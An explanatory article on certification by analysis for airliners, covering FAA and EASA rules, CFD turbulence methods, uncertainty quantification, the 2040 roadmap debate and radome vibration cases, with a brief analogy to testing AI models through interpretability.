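# Certification by analysis: where airflow simulation can replace aircraft tests, where it cannot, and the same question for AI interpretability

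## How airliners are shown to meet the rules, and what a flow simulation computes

Certification by analysis (CbA) means using validated calculations, in place of some tests, to show that an aircraft meets an airworthiness rule. Manufacturers want it because flight tests are slow and expensive, and a few are dangerous. The calculation is usually computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically solves the equations of airflow around a given shape. Regulators have accepted CFD for a few narrow tasks but still expect tests for most others, partly because of how the rules are worded and partly because of the physics of air.

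### Type certificates and means of compliance

An airliner design needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the whole design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The American rules for large airplanes are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Part 25 Airworthiness Standards* (2023) covers subjects including flight behavior (subpart B), structure (subpart C), engines, equipment and wiring. The European counterpart, CS-25, shares much of the numbering and often the exact wording.

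The applicant has to show compliance with each rule and state in advance how it will do so. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), a manual for the agency's own staff, lists ground test, flight test, analysis and similarity as the usual means of compliance. Similarity is the argument that a new design is close enough to an approved one for the old evidence to apply. EASA sorts the means under ten codes, MC0 to MC9, in its guidance to *21.A.11 Scope* and the paragraphs that follow it. Calculation is MC2, flight test is MC6 and simulation is MC8. EASA's table groups simulation with the tests, probably because "simulation" long meant a pilot flying a simulator.

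In FAA usage, the applicant "shows" compliance and the agency "finds" it. For flight tests, the applicant's pilots normally fly first and submit their results, and the FAA then chooses some of the tests to repeat. FAA staff have time to make only a small fraction of the findings, so the agency delegates most of them to designees, who are outside engineers authorized to act for it. The agency keeps decisions that are safety-critical or unusual for itself.

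EASA has a more explicit procedure for deciding how closely to review an item, and it means more paperwork for new uses of simulation. EASA weighs whether the item is novel, whether it is complex, how well the applicant has performed before, and how much harm noncompliance could do. If a safety-critical item is neither novel nor complex and the manufacturer has a high performance rating, the item falls into risk class 1, and EASA does not verify the data at all. If the manufacturer replaces the customary test with a simulation for the first time, which EASA lists as an example of novelty, the item moves to class 2. If the analysis is also sensitive to its assumptions and might leave only a small safety margin, the item counts as complex too and moves to class 3, where EASA reviews a large amount of the data. The extra scrutiny for novelty should fade once the manufacturer has used the method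 a few times.

### What the wording allows

Under § 25.21(a)(1), an applicant must show compliance with the flight rules by tests on an airplane of the type, "or by calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing" (eCFR, *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, current to August 2026).

The rules therefore allow calculation on two conditions. The calculation must rest on test results, so a manufacturer cannot certify a design on equations alone. It must also match the accuracy of testing, so the manufacturer needs to know how accurate the test would have been, which is difficult. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, a 2025 paper by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and other engineers from the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, acknowledges that the existing test-based process contains many uncertainties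 that nobody has quantified. The industry trusts that process because it has produced safe aircraft for decades, a record that a new method lacks.

Some rules require a demonstration in flight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.251 Vibration and buffeting* (2023) covers buffet, the shaking of an aircraft by unsteady airflow. Under paragraph (a), the airplane "must be demonstrated in flight" to be free of vibration and buffeting that would prevent continued safe flight. Paragraph (b) also requires a demonstration that no part of the airplane vibrates excessively, at speeds up to the highest that the test pilots reach in a dive. EASA's *CS 25.251 Vibration and buffeting* has the same wording. Paragraph (e) requires the applicant to "determine" the conditions at which buffet begins but does not specify how. Yet EASA's guidance on that paragraph describes flight tests beyond the buffet boundary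 as an acceptable way to prove that nothing hazardous happens there.

The requirement that compliance be "demonstrated in flight" has exceptions. When an applicant cannot meet a rule literally, the FAA may make a finding of an equivalent level of safety, which may record a different method of compliance from the one in the rule. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that both agencies have accepted CFD in this way for § 25.251(b), when a manufacturer adds an antenna fairing to an airplane that is already certified. The FAA always handles these findings itself.

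In its guidance, the *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), the FAA calls flight test "the preferred method to show compliance". Simulation may replace it where a flight would be too risky even with precautions, or where the crew would struggle to attain the required conditions, such as high crosswinds combined with a system failure. Simulation may also extend a reasonably broad flight test program, or repeat one scenario with many pilots. The FAA mostly has flight simulators in mind here, but its demand for validation applies equally to CFD. Flight data must support the simulation for the conditions of interest, though the data need not come from those exact conditions. The FAA expects higher fidelity the closer a case is to failing the rule.

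There is no official list of flight regimes in which analysis is unacceptable. An applicant has to infer the exclusions from the wording of each rule, the guidance on it, and, most importantly, whether anyone has proved that calculation is accurate enough in that regime. For example, nothing in § 25.21 forbids an applicant to compute a stall, but the applicant would have to show that the answer is as good as a measured one. In its guidance to *CS 25.301 Loads*, EASA writes that some methods for estimating the loads from buffeting "have very little theoretical foundation". For structures, by contrast, the FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) makes testing the default and analysis an exception that the applicant has to justify.

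### From the equations to a mesh

CFD starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a viscous fluid. The momentum equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air:

ρ (∂**u**/∂t + **u**·∇**u**) = −∇p + ∇·**τ**

Here ρ is density, **u** velocity, p pressure and **τ** the viscous stress, the friction between layers of air moving at different speeds. The left side is mass times acceleration and the right side is force, both per unit volume. Nobody can solve these equations on paper for a shape like an airplane, so engineers solve them approximately. They fill the space around the airplane with a mesh of small cells, packed most tightly near the surface. In each cell the code stores one value each for density, velocity and energy. It then calculates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses each face into the neighboring cells,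 updates the stored values, and repeats until they stop changing or until it has covered the period of interest. Adding up pressure and friction over the surface gives lift, drag and the loads on each part.

Turbulence makes the airflow around an airliner hard to simulate. Friction slows the air in a thin boundary layer next to the wing, and most of the air in that layer moves in eddies of many sizes. On an airliner in cruise, the layer grows to several centimeters thick, while its smallest eddies measure around a hundredth of a millimeter. The range of sizes widens with the Reynolds number (speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity), which is roughly 45 million for an airliner wing in cruise. A mesh fine enough for every eddy would permit a direct numerical simulation, which uses no turbulence model. In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), Philippe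 Spalart estimated that this would take about 10¹⁶ mesh points for a complete vehicle, and guessed that computers would be ready for it around 2080.

Every practical method therefore computes some of the turbulence, or none of it, and models the rest.

**RANS**, for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes, computes none of the turbulence directly. It splits the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation, then averages the equations. A fluctuation averages to zero by definition, but a product of two fluctuations generally does not. For example, air moving toward a wing's surface tends to be faster than the air it displaces, so on average the eddies carry momentum toward the wing. The averaged equations contain six such products, called the Reynolds stresses, but don't determine their values. A turbulence model estimates them using formulas whose constants researchers have fitted to measurements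 of simple flows. The accuracy of the computed average flow depends on how closely the flow being simulated resembles those simple flows.

**LES**, or large-eddy simulation, computes the larger eddies as they move and models only those too small for the mesh. This works well far from the surface, because small eddies behave much alike everywhere. Close to the surface, even the larger eddies are tiny, so the mesh must be much finer and the simulation takes far more computation. Wall-modeled LES (WMLES) avoids most of that computation by using a simpler model of the thin layer next to the surface to supply the wall friction to the main simulation. Hybrid methods reduce the computation further by using RANS for the whole boundary layer where the flow follows the surface and switching to LES where it has broken away.

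Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin, in *Grid-point requirements for large eddy simulation* (2012), worked out that the mesh grows in proportion to the Reynolds number Re for WMLES, to Re^(13/7) for LES that resolves the wall region, and to Re^(37/14) for direct simulation. A typical wind-tunnel model might be tested at a tenth of the full-scale Reynolds number, so the last column below shows roughly how many times larger the mesh must be for the real airplane than for the model.

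| Method | Computes | Models | Mesh points at ten times the Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | Every eddy | Nothing | About 440 times as many |
| Wall-resolved LES | Larger eddies, down to the surface | Eddies smaller than the mesh | About 72 times as many |
| WMLES | Larger eddies, except right at the surface | Small eddies and the layer next to the surface | 10 times as many |
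| Hybrid RANS–LES | Larger eddies where the flow has separated | All turbulence in attached boundary layers, small eddies elsewhere | Somewhat more |
| RANS | The average flow | All turbulence | Somewhat more |

In the early 2020s, a RANS solution for a whole airliner, on about a hundred million cells, took some hours on a cluster with around a thousand processor cores. That is fast enough to repeat for hundreds of flight conditions. WMLES had only just become practical. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (2021), Konrad Goc and colleagues simulated a realistic airliner model in landing configuration in less than a day. Each run covered one flight condition at wind-tunnel scale. A flight-scale run takes many times more computation because it needs more time steps as well as a larger mesh.

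### Attached and separated flow

Air speeds up over the front of a wing and slows down toward the back, where it moves against rising pressure. The air nearest the surface has already lost much of its momentum to friction. If the pressure rises too steeply, that air stops and then reverses, and the flow above it leaves the surface, which is called separation. Separation reduces lift and makes the flow unsteady. A shock wave on the wing, which forms when the air goes faster than sound and then slows abruptly, can also cause separation.

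Cruise is the easy case because the flow is attached nearly everywhere. The boundary layer is thin and changes slowly along the wing, much like the flat-plate flows on which researchers tuned the turbulence models. An error in the model changes the friction slightly and the lift hardly at all, since lift depends mostly on the shape of the wing. When the flow separates, the eddies become large and their form depends on the particular geometry, so constants fitted to other flows work poorly. The position of the separation line also changes the pressure over the whole wing, which moves the line again, so a small modeling error can grow into a large one. These problems affect RANS most, because it computes only an average and cannot capture the unsteadiness that shakes the aircraft.

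### The edges of the flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which an airplane may fly. The load factor is lift divided by weight, which is 1 g in level flight and more in a turn or a pull-up. For example, Bekemeyer and colleagues place the cruise of the NASA Common Research Model, a public airliner design for testing simulations, at Mach 0.85 and 35,000 feet.

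On a chart with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side, **stall** lies on the left. Lift equals ½ρV² times wing area times the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. As the airplane slows, it needs a higher coefficient, until the wing reaches its maximum, CLmax, and separation spreads across it. The cruise figures imply a weight of about 6,000 newtons per square meter of wing. If CLmax with flaps retracted were 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the stall speed at sea level would be about 158 knots. Pilots take off and land at set margins above stall speed, so the accuracy of CFD at maximum lift matters a good deal.

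The speed limits are on the right. The maximum operating limit, VMO/MMO, is Mach 0.89 for this design at 35,000 feet. (V stands for a speed and M for a Mach number, whichever is the limit at a given altitude.) The **dive speed** is higher, at 370 knots at sea level or Mach 0.96 at 30,000 feet, to leave a margin for upsets and mistakes. At the sea-level dive speed, the air's dynamic pressure is 22,191 newtons per square meter, 1.8 times its value in cruise. Designers set a dive speed called VD/MD, and test pilots demonstrate one called VDF/MDF, which is the one in § 25.251(b).

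**Buffet onset** limits the top of the flight envelope. The wing needs a higher lift coefficient in the thin air at high altitude, and also in a turn. At high Mach numbers, the shock on the wing strengthens until the flow behind it separates and the airplane begins to shake. EASA defines the onset as the lowest buffet intensity that the crew consistently notices during maneuvers in smooth air. The agency accepts as a ceiling the highest altitude at which the airplane can pull an extra 0.3 g without reaching that point, which is enough for a level turn at about 40 degrees of bank. For the Common Research Model, the extra 0.3 g raises the required lift coefficient from 0.5 in steady cruise to 0.65.

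Flow separation causes both stall and buffet onset, and a dive strengthens the shocks that can trigger separation. The rules concentrate on the edges of the flight envelope because that is where airplanes get into trouble, and CFD is also weakest there.

### Verification, validation and prediction

Engineers use four terms to describe how far a simulation can be trusted. **Verification** checks that the code solves its equations correctly. **Validation** checks the predictions against measurements of the real system. **Uncertainty quantification** (UQ) estimates how far off a prediction may be, given all sources of error together. **Predictive capability** is the ability to predict, with stated uncertainty, in conditions where nobody has validated the model.

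In an invented example, an engineer computes the air load on an antenna fairing with three meshes, each twice as fine as the one before, and gets 1,000, 1,040 and 1,050 newtons. The second increase is a quarter of the first, so the results are converging on about 1,053 newtons, and the finest mesh is off by only 3. Estimating this mesh error is part of verification. Validation compares the result with a wind-tunnel test at the same conditions, which gives 1,100 newtons, give or take 20. The computed load is therefore nearly 50 newtons too low. A finer mesh would not remove this error, because it comes from the turbulence model. Engineers call this model-form uncertainty. UQ combines it with the remaining mesh error, the tunnel's error and unknowns such as the air pressure inside the fairing to give a range for the true load.

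All of this holds at the tunnel's conditions, say Mach 0.85, but the load that matters for the certificate occurs in a dive at Mach 0.96, where the engineer has no measurement. To give that load a justified uncertainty range, the engineer has to argue how the error found at Mach 0.85 carries over to Mach 0.96. Bekemeyer and colleagues treat this as the central problem, since the conditions without validation are the ones where a manufacturer hopes to skip the flight test. They list 21 sources of uncertainty for a simple fairing. Their list leaves out unknown unknowns and rare events such as bird strikes, which designers cover with safety factors, and they suggest that these may still require physical tests. The NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis includes a separate development track for uncertainty quantification (UQ).

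### The inside of an AI model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, often dozens, each of which combines and transforms them using weights set during training. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and there are typically thousands per token at every layer. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, which an aerodynamicist cannot do for air, but the activations are not labeled with what they represent. Interpretability is the study of these computations to explain or predict a model's behavior. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that track something meaningful, for instance with linear probes,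 which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from the activations. They also change activations deliberately and observe how the output changes.

Developers mostly judge AI models by black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs. These tests can cover only a tiny part of what users will type, and some of the most worrying behavior would appear only in situations that testers cannot stage safely or convincingly. The FAA accepts simulation for much the same reasons, when a flight would be too dangerous or its conditions too hard to reach. So, as in aviation, the question is when an analysis of the inside may replace a test of behavior. The two conditions that Section 25.21(a)(1) sets for airplanes are also sensible to apply to an interpretability result. One can ask which tests the analysis is based on, and whether it is as accurate as the test it would replace.

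## The NASA-sponsored roadmap to 2040 and the argument over it

In 2018 NASA gave Boeing an award, named CbA2040, to plan how simulation could take over more of certification. *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2021), the resulting paper by Timothy Mauery and eight colleagues, sets out what its subtitle calls a "20-year Vision for Virtual Flight and Engine Testing". Mauery's co-authors included Jeffrey Slotnick and John Schaefer of Boeing, Juan Alonso of Stanford University, Dimitri Mavriplis of the University of Wyoming and Gorazd Medic from the United Technologies Research Center.

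The guide grew out of an earlier NASA study, *CFD Vision 2030* (2014), which Slotnick also led. That study focused on tools and called for codes that predict turbulence and separation from physics, with an estimate of the error. It also called for automatic meshing, efficient use of the largest computers, and links to simulations of structures and other disciplines. The guide covers what engineers would have to do with such tools before a regulator accepted the results.

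### The goal for 2040

*Advancing CFD Vision 2030* (Slotnick, 2021) describes the goal in four parts. Engineers should be able to simulate a full-scale airplane and its engines as one system, accurately and with a reasonable amount of computing. They should quantify the uncertainty in the results and validate the simulations against full-scale data from the critical airplane and engine tests. Manufacturers could then use the simulations for certification. Full-scale data on a flying airplane come from flight tests, so manufacturers would need to run many careful flight tests before simulation could replace any.

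The guide's suggested uses include a minor design change, the antenna fairing on an airliner that is already certified. Simulating slow flight close to the stall is far more ambitious, and Slotnick gives it a separate timetable that begins with wind-tunnel models and ends with a full-scale airplane in a steadily tightening turn. In that last step, engineers would feed the computed forces into a flight simulator and compare its motion with a real flight. Slotnick put this at 15 years or more from 2021, so the method would be ready in 2036 at the earliest, leaving at most four years to persuade the regulators before 2040.

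The cost and duration of physical testing explain the interest in certification by analysis. In *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification* (2025), Stephen Cook of Northrop Grumman cites a cost of about 2.4 billion euros for the initial certification of the Airbus A350-900, around a fifth of the cost of the whole program. Alonso told the journalist Keith Button for *Flying digitally* (2022) that flying the certification maneuvers alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. Anthony Waas, an engineer at the University of Michigan, writes in Aerospace America that a physical test of a structural part can cost 100 times as much as a virtual one and take months to prepare, while the computation takes hours.

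None of these figures gives the net saving, because a manufacturer also has to pay for the validation tests. Saving money may not be the main reason to certify by analysis. Uwe Kerlin, a loads expert at Airbus, begins his list of reasons in *Certification by Analysis* (2022) with avoiding the surprises that companies typically discover in flight test, when the airplane is already built and changes are expensive.

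### Six tasks for the applicant

A month before the guide appeared, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, published a more practical document, *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021), also known as R-154-2021. More than 50 people from industry, research and the regulatory agencies contributed to it. It covers CFD, calculations based on wind-tunnel results, and flight simulation with or without a pilot. It is meant for use with the rules on performance and handling, steady loads, and aeroelastic stability, which is the airplane's resistance to destructive interaction between the airflow and a flexing structure.

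It recommends six tasks. The fairing from the earlier example shows what each might involve:

1. **Configuration and process management.** The applicant keeps track of the shape, the code version and the settings behind every result, so that everyone can confirm that the fairing in the computer is the one on the airplane.
2. **Verification of the models.** This concerns the code itself, whatever the shape of the fairing.
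3. **Verification that the models were applied correctly.** A sound code still gives the wrong load if an engineer enters the wrong altitude or makes the mesh too coarse.
4. **Validation of the models.** For the fairing, this is the comparison with the wind tunnel.
5. **Justification that the analysis is adequate despite its errors.** A load that comes out 50 newtons too low is harmless if the attachments can carry twice the load, and serious if they are close to their limit.
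6. **A summary assessment of applicability.** The applicant argues that all this evidence covers the particular rule and the particular flight conditions.

AIAA does not endorse any method for any rule. It leaves that decision to the applicant and the regulator, so a manufacturer could complete all six tasks and still have to fly the test. The first four tasks mostly require diligence and data. The fifth is much harder because, as Bekemeyer and colleagues read the document, the applicant must reach the same level of confidence as if flight tests alone had shown compliance. That requires an estimate of how wrong the simulation might be.

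### Why uncertainty became the central problem

Schaefer, Romero and colleagues write in *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications* that engineers can manage without a formal estimate of uncertainty in cruise, where they generally understand how their models behave. Certification also covers conditions outside cruise. Alonso told Button that for many of the conditions in a certification program, the predictions are not accurate enough to replace a flight, and nobody knows their margin of error. He called quantified uncertainty "absolutely necessary" for credibility with regulators, and said that none of the research on model errors was yet ready for use.

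A 2022 thesis, *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, shows what a finished estimate might look like. The method starts from predictions of an airplane's aerodynamics, each with a range of uncertainty, and draws many slightly different sample airplanes from those ranges. A flight simulator then takes each sample through a maneuver from the FAA's flight test guide, and the share that pass is the estimated probability that the real airplane will pass. If the share is too low, the designers can change the airplane or use a more accurate method to narrow the ranges. The thesis describes this as a design aid that will not replace real airworthiness tests any time soon.

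The method is only as good as the uncertainty estimates that go into it. The position paper *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2024) sorts the obstacles to better estimates into four groups. It was written by Schaefer, Bekemeyer and two colleagues, who came from Boeing, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), NASA and Airbus. Bekemeyer and colleagues explained the groups further in 2025.

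The roadmap puts "mindset and awareness" first. Certification relies heavily on customary methods and engineering judgment, and manufacturers, academics and regulators do not yet share a language for discussing uncertainty. The roadmap describes changing this as a major challenge in itself.

Under "tools and capabilities", the difficulty is to carry uncertainties through a chain of simulations, from airflow to loads to stresses. Some uncertainties are random, such as small variations between manufactured parts, and can be described well by a probability distribution. Others come from a lack of knowledge. A turbulence model that is wrong for a certain flow is wrong every time, so it makes little sense to treat its error as random. A sound method has to handle both kinds, even though running each simulation just once takes a lot of computing.

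The most awkward obstacle seems to be in the third group, "data and benchmarks", because reducing testing may first require more of it. Manufacturers test to show that the finished airplane is good, and pay less attention to whether the underlying models are. They seldom repeat a test just to learn how much its result varies, but uncertainty quantification would need those repetitions. It is also unclear how far the data from one airplane would apply to the next design.

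The last group, "applied research and established processes", concerns a shortage of worked examples. Researchers have plenty of methods but have rarely applied them to an industrial-scale problem involving several disciplines. Schaefer and colleagues expect wider use of certification by analysis between 2040 and 2050 if the obstacles are overcome. Schaefer also co-wrote the 2021 guide, and the target year of its 20-year vision is now the early end of the forecast range.

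### A shared problem, with the pass mark left open

The 2025 challenge problem is meant to provide a worked example. Bekemeyer and colleagues ask each team to add an antenna fairing to NASA's public airliner design, compute the air loads and the strength of the attachments, and state how confident they are that the design meets the rules. Manufacturers have certified large antennas by analysis since the early 2000s, and the organizers call the structural half of the exercise "purely academic" because accepted methods for it already exist. The organizers chose a familiar problem because they mainly want to see how each team handles its uncertainties. They hope the same procedures will later work for rules where regulators do not yet accept analysis.

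The organizers published the problem in July 2025 without a firm commitment for new measurements, and planned to identify reference data by the end of that year. The teams are due to present their results at an AIAA conference in January 2027, after two rounds of meetings in 2026.

Those results will not settle how much confidence is enough. If a team reports 99% confidence that the attachments will hold, for example, there is no agreed level to judge it against. The organizers recognize that real certification would need one, but they left it out of the exercise because setting it would take much more discussion with the authorities.

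In his comments to Button, Alonso gives two reasonable but very different standards for a simulation used in certification. At one point he says it need only be "as good as the flight test". Elsewhere he says that, as a member of the flying public, he would want it to prove that the airplane meets its safety threshold at least 99.9999% of the time.

The second standard is much stricter. An engineer needs about three million runs without a failure to show by plain sampling, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a million. Button reports that a RANS solution for a whole airliner in cruise takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores. At that rate, three million solutions would occupy a machine with 100,000 cores for between three and seven years. Engineers can shorten this by fitting a faster approximation to a limited number of full simulations, but the approximation adds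 its own error. Every run would also use the same turbulence model, so no number of runs would reveal that the model was wrong.

No flight test meets that standard either, since no crew flies a maneuver three million times. Much of the present system's safety comes from margins written into the rules. A wing that must withstand 2.5 g in service has to survive 3.75 g in a ground test. The more realistic of Alonso's two standards is that a simulation be as good as a test, in which case it could replace the test and keep the same margins.

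### How many tests could go

Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial airplanes, told Button he expects that analysis could eventually replace half of the flight conditions in a certification program. He also thinks it could cover situations that no test pilot could safely fly, such as the failure of several engines at once. Replacing half of the conditions would not necessarily halve the cost or the danger, because if manufacturers remove the conditions where simulation is most reliable, they will mostly remove the easy flights.

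The European regulator, EASA, takes a position compatible with Gregg's but commits to much less. Willem Doeland, a specialist in structures and materials at the agency, told Button that it decides case by case. For a derivative of a certified airplane, virtual tests have begun to replace some physical ones, if the manufacturer has validated its model with flight and ground tests. EASA considers what has changed in the structure, materials and systems, whether the airplane will fly higher, faster or in different temperatures, and its own experience with the applicant and the software. Doeland said that the further a design moves from what the agency is comfortable with, the more additional testing it needs, and that the FAA thinks the same way. The FAA did not answer Button's questions.

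Doeland's rule is sensible, but it undercuts one of the main hopes for the technology. Alonso is excited about certification by analysis because it might allow airplanes that nobody knows how to certify today, such as blended wing bodies, where wing and fuselage merge. Cord Rossow of DLR argued similarly in *Towards Certification by Analysis for Flight Characteristics* (2022) that aviation has to develop new propulsion and much more efficient aircraft by 2050, quickly and at high risk, and that this will require analysis across the whole flight envelope. But these designs are the furthest from EASA's experience and have the least data for validation. For the next decade or so, analysis will probably save the most effort on airplanes that closely resemble existing ones.

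### Oberkampf's objection

William Oberkampf answered Button's article with a short letter to the magazine, *The limits of certification by analysis*. He co-wrote a standard textbook on verification and validation, which the organizers of the challenge problem cite for their definition of predictive capability. When a simulation combines several complex physical processes, he writes, its results "should be viewed more as expert opinion than physics-based simulation". He also writes that regulators, who are responsible for judging the accuracy of what a manufacturer submits, lack the knowledge and resources to do so.

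On the first point, the simulation does contain physics, but its answer also depends on the analyst's choice of turbulence model, mesh and method for exchanging data between the airflow and structural codes. Two competent teams may therefore disagree, as two experts might. Oberkampf adds that the manufacturer's management decides how to balance accuracy against budget and schedule.

The proposed remedy is to have many teams solve the same problem and compare their answers. AIAA's prediction workshops already do this for CFD and check the results against wind-tunnel measurements. The challenge problem extends the comparison to the teams' stated uncertainties. If the answers differ by more than the error ranges the teams report, Oberkampf will have been right, at least about this class of problem. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because teams that use similar turbulence models can all be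 wrong in the same direction.

The exercise is also easier than the cases that worry Oberkampf. Participants may treat the fairing as rigid and the flow as steady. The air loads pass to the structural model, but the organizers left out the question of whether this one-way exchange is valid when the structure bends and changes the flow. They also rely on established good practice to handle numerical solution error, although Oberkampf names it as a common source of trouble. These simplifications are fair for a first attempt, but a success in January 2027 would provide little evidence about simulations of a flexible airplane near the stall, with its control system reacting to disturbed air.

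Analysis used for certification should be conservative, meaning that its errors fall on the safe side, and Rossow questions whether uncertainty quantification is enough to ensure that. An estimated error range helps only if it also covers unanticipated errors. He also notes that accurate flight data are very difficult to obtain and that manufacturers keep their data private, which makes independent checks hard.

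Oberkampf is less convincing when he calls physical testing "robust, convincing, and unequivocal". Alonso points out that slight changes in wind, temperature or the finish of a wing's leading edge can shift a flight test result. The 2011 crash of a Gulfstream G650, one of the failures Oberkampf says engineers must learn from, happened during a flight test, and investigators concluded that a simulation could have warned the company beforehand. Still, Oberkampf could have stressed more that a physical test includes all the physics, whether or not anyone thought to model it.

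His second point, about the regulators, has held up better. Button had reported only that EASA lacked a knowledge base for judging software, and Oberkampf extended the claim to the FAA. Three years later, Cook still listed the digital skills of the certification workforce among four main challenges, along with culture, collaboration and the credibility of the models. He also noted that modelers have concentrated on airplanes working normally, while many of the rules are about what happens when something fails.

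According to Doeland, EASA's answer is to push software developers to write their own quality standards, and to place more trust in widely used programs, whose many users have probably found the bugs. This helps ensure that the code is correct, but it does little to address Oberkampf's main concern, since a well-tested program can still apply the wrong turbulence model to a difficult flow.

Better records would help more. *Next Steps Towards Certification by Analysis* (2022), by Olivia Pinon Fischer and Dimitri Mavris of Georgia Tech, draws partly on the 2021 guide and proposes that manufacturers keep a traceable history of every simulation, including its inputs, assumptions, validated range and reviewers. A regulator could then see how a number was produced. Northrop Grumman has proposed a nine-level scale for rating models by the quality of their data, the depth of review and the treatment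 of uncertainty, and Cook suggests that a model should reach level 8 before being used for certification by analysis. Both ideas make reviewing easier, but they still require competent reviewers.

The FAA already depends heavily on the engineers who produce the data, but its own pilots can repeat a few of the flight tests and compare the results. For simulation, the natural counterpart would be for the agency to commission a separate team to simulate selected cases, and none of the remedies above provides for that. Until one does, Oberkampf's complaint applies to any simulation too complex for the agency to check by simpler means.

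### Where the program stands in 2026

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to write down what they will accept. The FAA has drafted a change to its flight test guide that would add guidance on using analysis for the vibration and buffeting rule, § 25.251(b). In Europe, the standards organization EUROCAE has produced *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, which treats simulation as a means of compliance for the handling of aircraft that take off vertically. Both documents are narrow, which fits Doeland's account of how acceptance grows.

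Computing has advanced faster. Alonso predicted in 2022 that LES would cost no more than RANS within five to ten years, largely because graphics processors can run such codes perhaps 30 times faster than conventional chips. In May 2025 NASA held a workshop on its effort to predict maximum lift as accurately as a flight test does. In Aerospace America's review of that year, David Schuster and Mujeeb Malik reported encouraging progress and credited graphics processors with making such simulations practical for engineering. Cheaper runs ease the "tools and capabilities" obstacle but do not reduce the shortage of validation data.

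DLR has tried the approach on the flaps of an Airbus A320, with people from the certification authorities on the team. Markus Fischer, the DLR board member responsible for aeronautics, said at the Berlin air show in June 2026 that the team had compared the virtual results with existing test results and "it worked" (Aviation Week, *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner*, 2026). That is encouraging, though matching existing measurements is easier than predicting new ones. Including the authorities may be the more useful part of the trial, because they can learn how the method works and discuss what they would accept while it is still being developed.

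Fischer also confirmed what the position paper had implied about testing: "At the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust." Somebody has to pay for those tests before the savings arrive. He was "pretty sure" that the European Union's next research funding program would include certification by analysis, but this was a hopeful forecast from one of the likely recipients, made while the program was still in preparation.

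## Adding an antenna fairing: a dive test replaced by simulation

Radomes are the clearest case of regulators accepting CFD instead of a flight test. A radome is the streamlined cover over the satellite antenna that airplanes with onboard internet usually carry on top of the fuselage. Many airplanes get one years after their type was certified. The company making the change applies for a supplemental type certificate, which approves only the modification, but the company has to reconsider every rule that the modification might affect. One of them is § 25.251(b), the vibration rule that calls for a dive to VDF/MDF.

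### How a radome could shake the tail

A radome adds a bump to a surface that was smooth when test pilots first dived the airplane. Air speeds up over the bump. Near the speed of sound, this can create a shock that separates the flow, and the resulting eddies travel back along the fuselage toward the fin and tailplane. The tail shakes if the eddies are strong enough and arrive at a rate close to one of the structure's natural frequencies. In its draft change to the flight test guide, the FAA counts vibration as excessive if it could damage or fatigue the structure, tire or annoy the pilots enough to interfere with their work, or make the instruments hard to read.

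A related problem has occurred in service. EASA's *Fuselage* (2019) is an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition, for Airbus A330s and A340s with a particular radome. After reports of loud noise in the rear cabin, inspectors found that a small emergency-beacon antenna behind the radome had come loose and that the fuselage skin under it had cracked. EASA thought a vortex from the radome could explain the vibration, and warned that the damage might cause a loss of cabin pressure. It ordered inspections as often as every 250 flight hours. Airbus's permanent fix was to move the beacon antenna out of the vortex.

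According to PaxEx.Aero's *Loose ELT antenna impacts 2Ku deployments* (2018), the problem affected Iberia, Air France and KLM but not Virgin Atlantic, which had mounted its radome further forward. The position of a radome can therefore matter as much as its shape. The case also shows that a radome can damage an easily overlooked part in ordinary service, well below dive speed. It is not evidence for or against CFD, because EASA's directive does not describe how Airbus originally showed compliance with the vibration rule. In *Installation of Antennas on Large Aeroplanes (CS‐25)* (2025), EASA asks applicants to pay particular attention to interference between several antennas, because experience in service has shown that it can be significant.

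### What the applicant submits

An applicant who wants to rely on analysis here needs a finding of equivalent safety. Bekemeyer and colleagues cite two that the FAA made for individual projects, one for a large antenna on the Airbus A330-200 series and one for a radome on the Boeing 737-8. EASA first proposed a general finding in 2016. The current version, *Vibration and Buffeting* (document M-TS-0000492, issue 2), is dated April 23, 2024. The FAA's draft follows it closely, often in the same words.

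Both documents require the applicant to show that the modification leaves the original flight demonstration valid. This is a smaller task than proving from scratch that the modified airplane is free of vibration. The applicant may propose any suitable combination of similarity, flow analysis, vibration analysis, and flight tests to a lower speed as evidence.

To argue from similarity, the applicant compares the radome with ones the regulator has already approved. The comparison covers each radome's size, shape and location, the airplane that carries it and the speeds that airplane reaches. The applicant also has to consider how the earlier applicant showed compliance. This matters because a radome approved because it resembled another is weaker support than one flown to dive speed.

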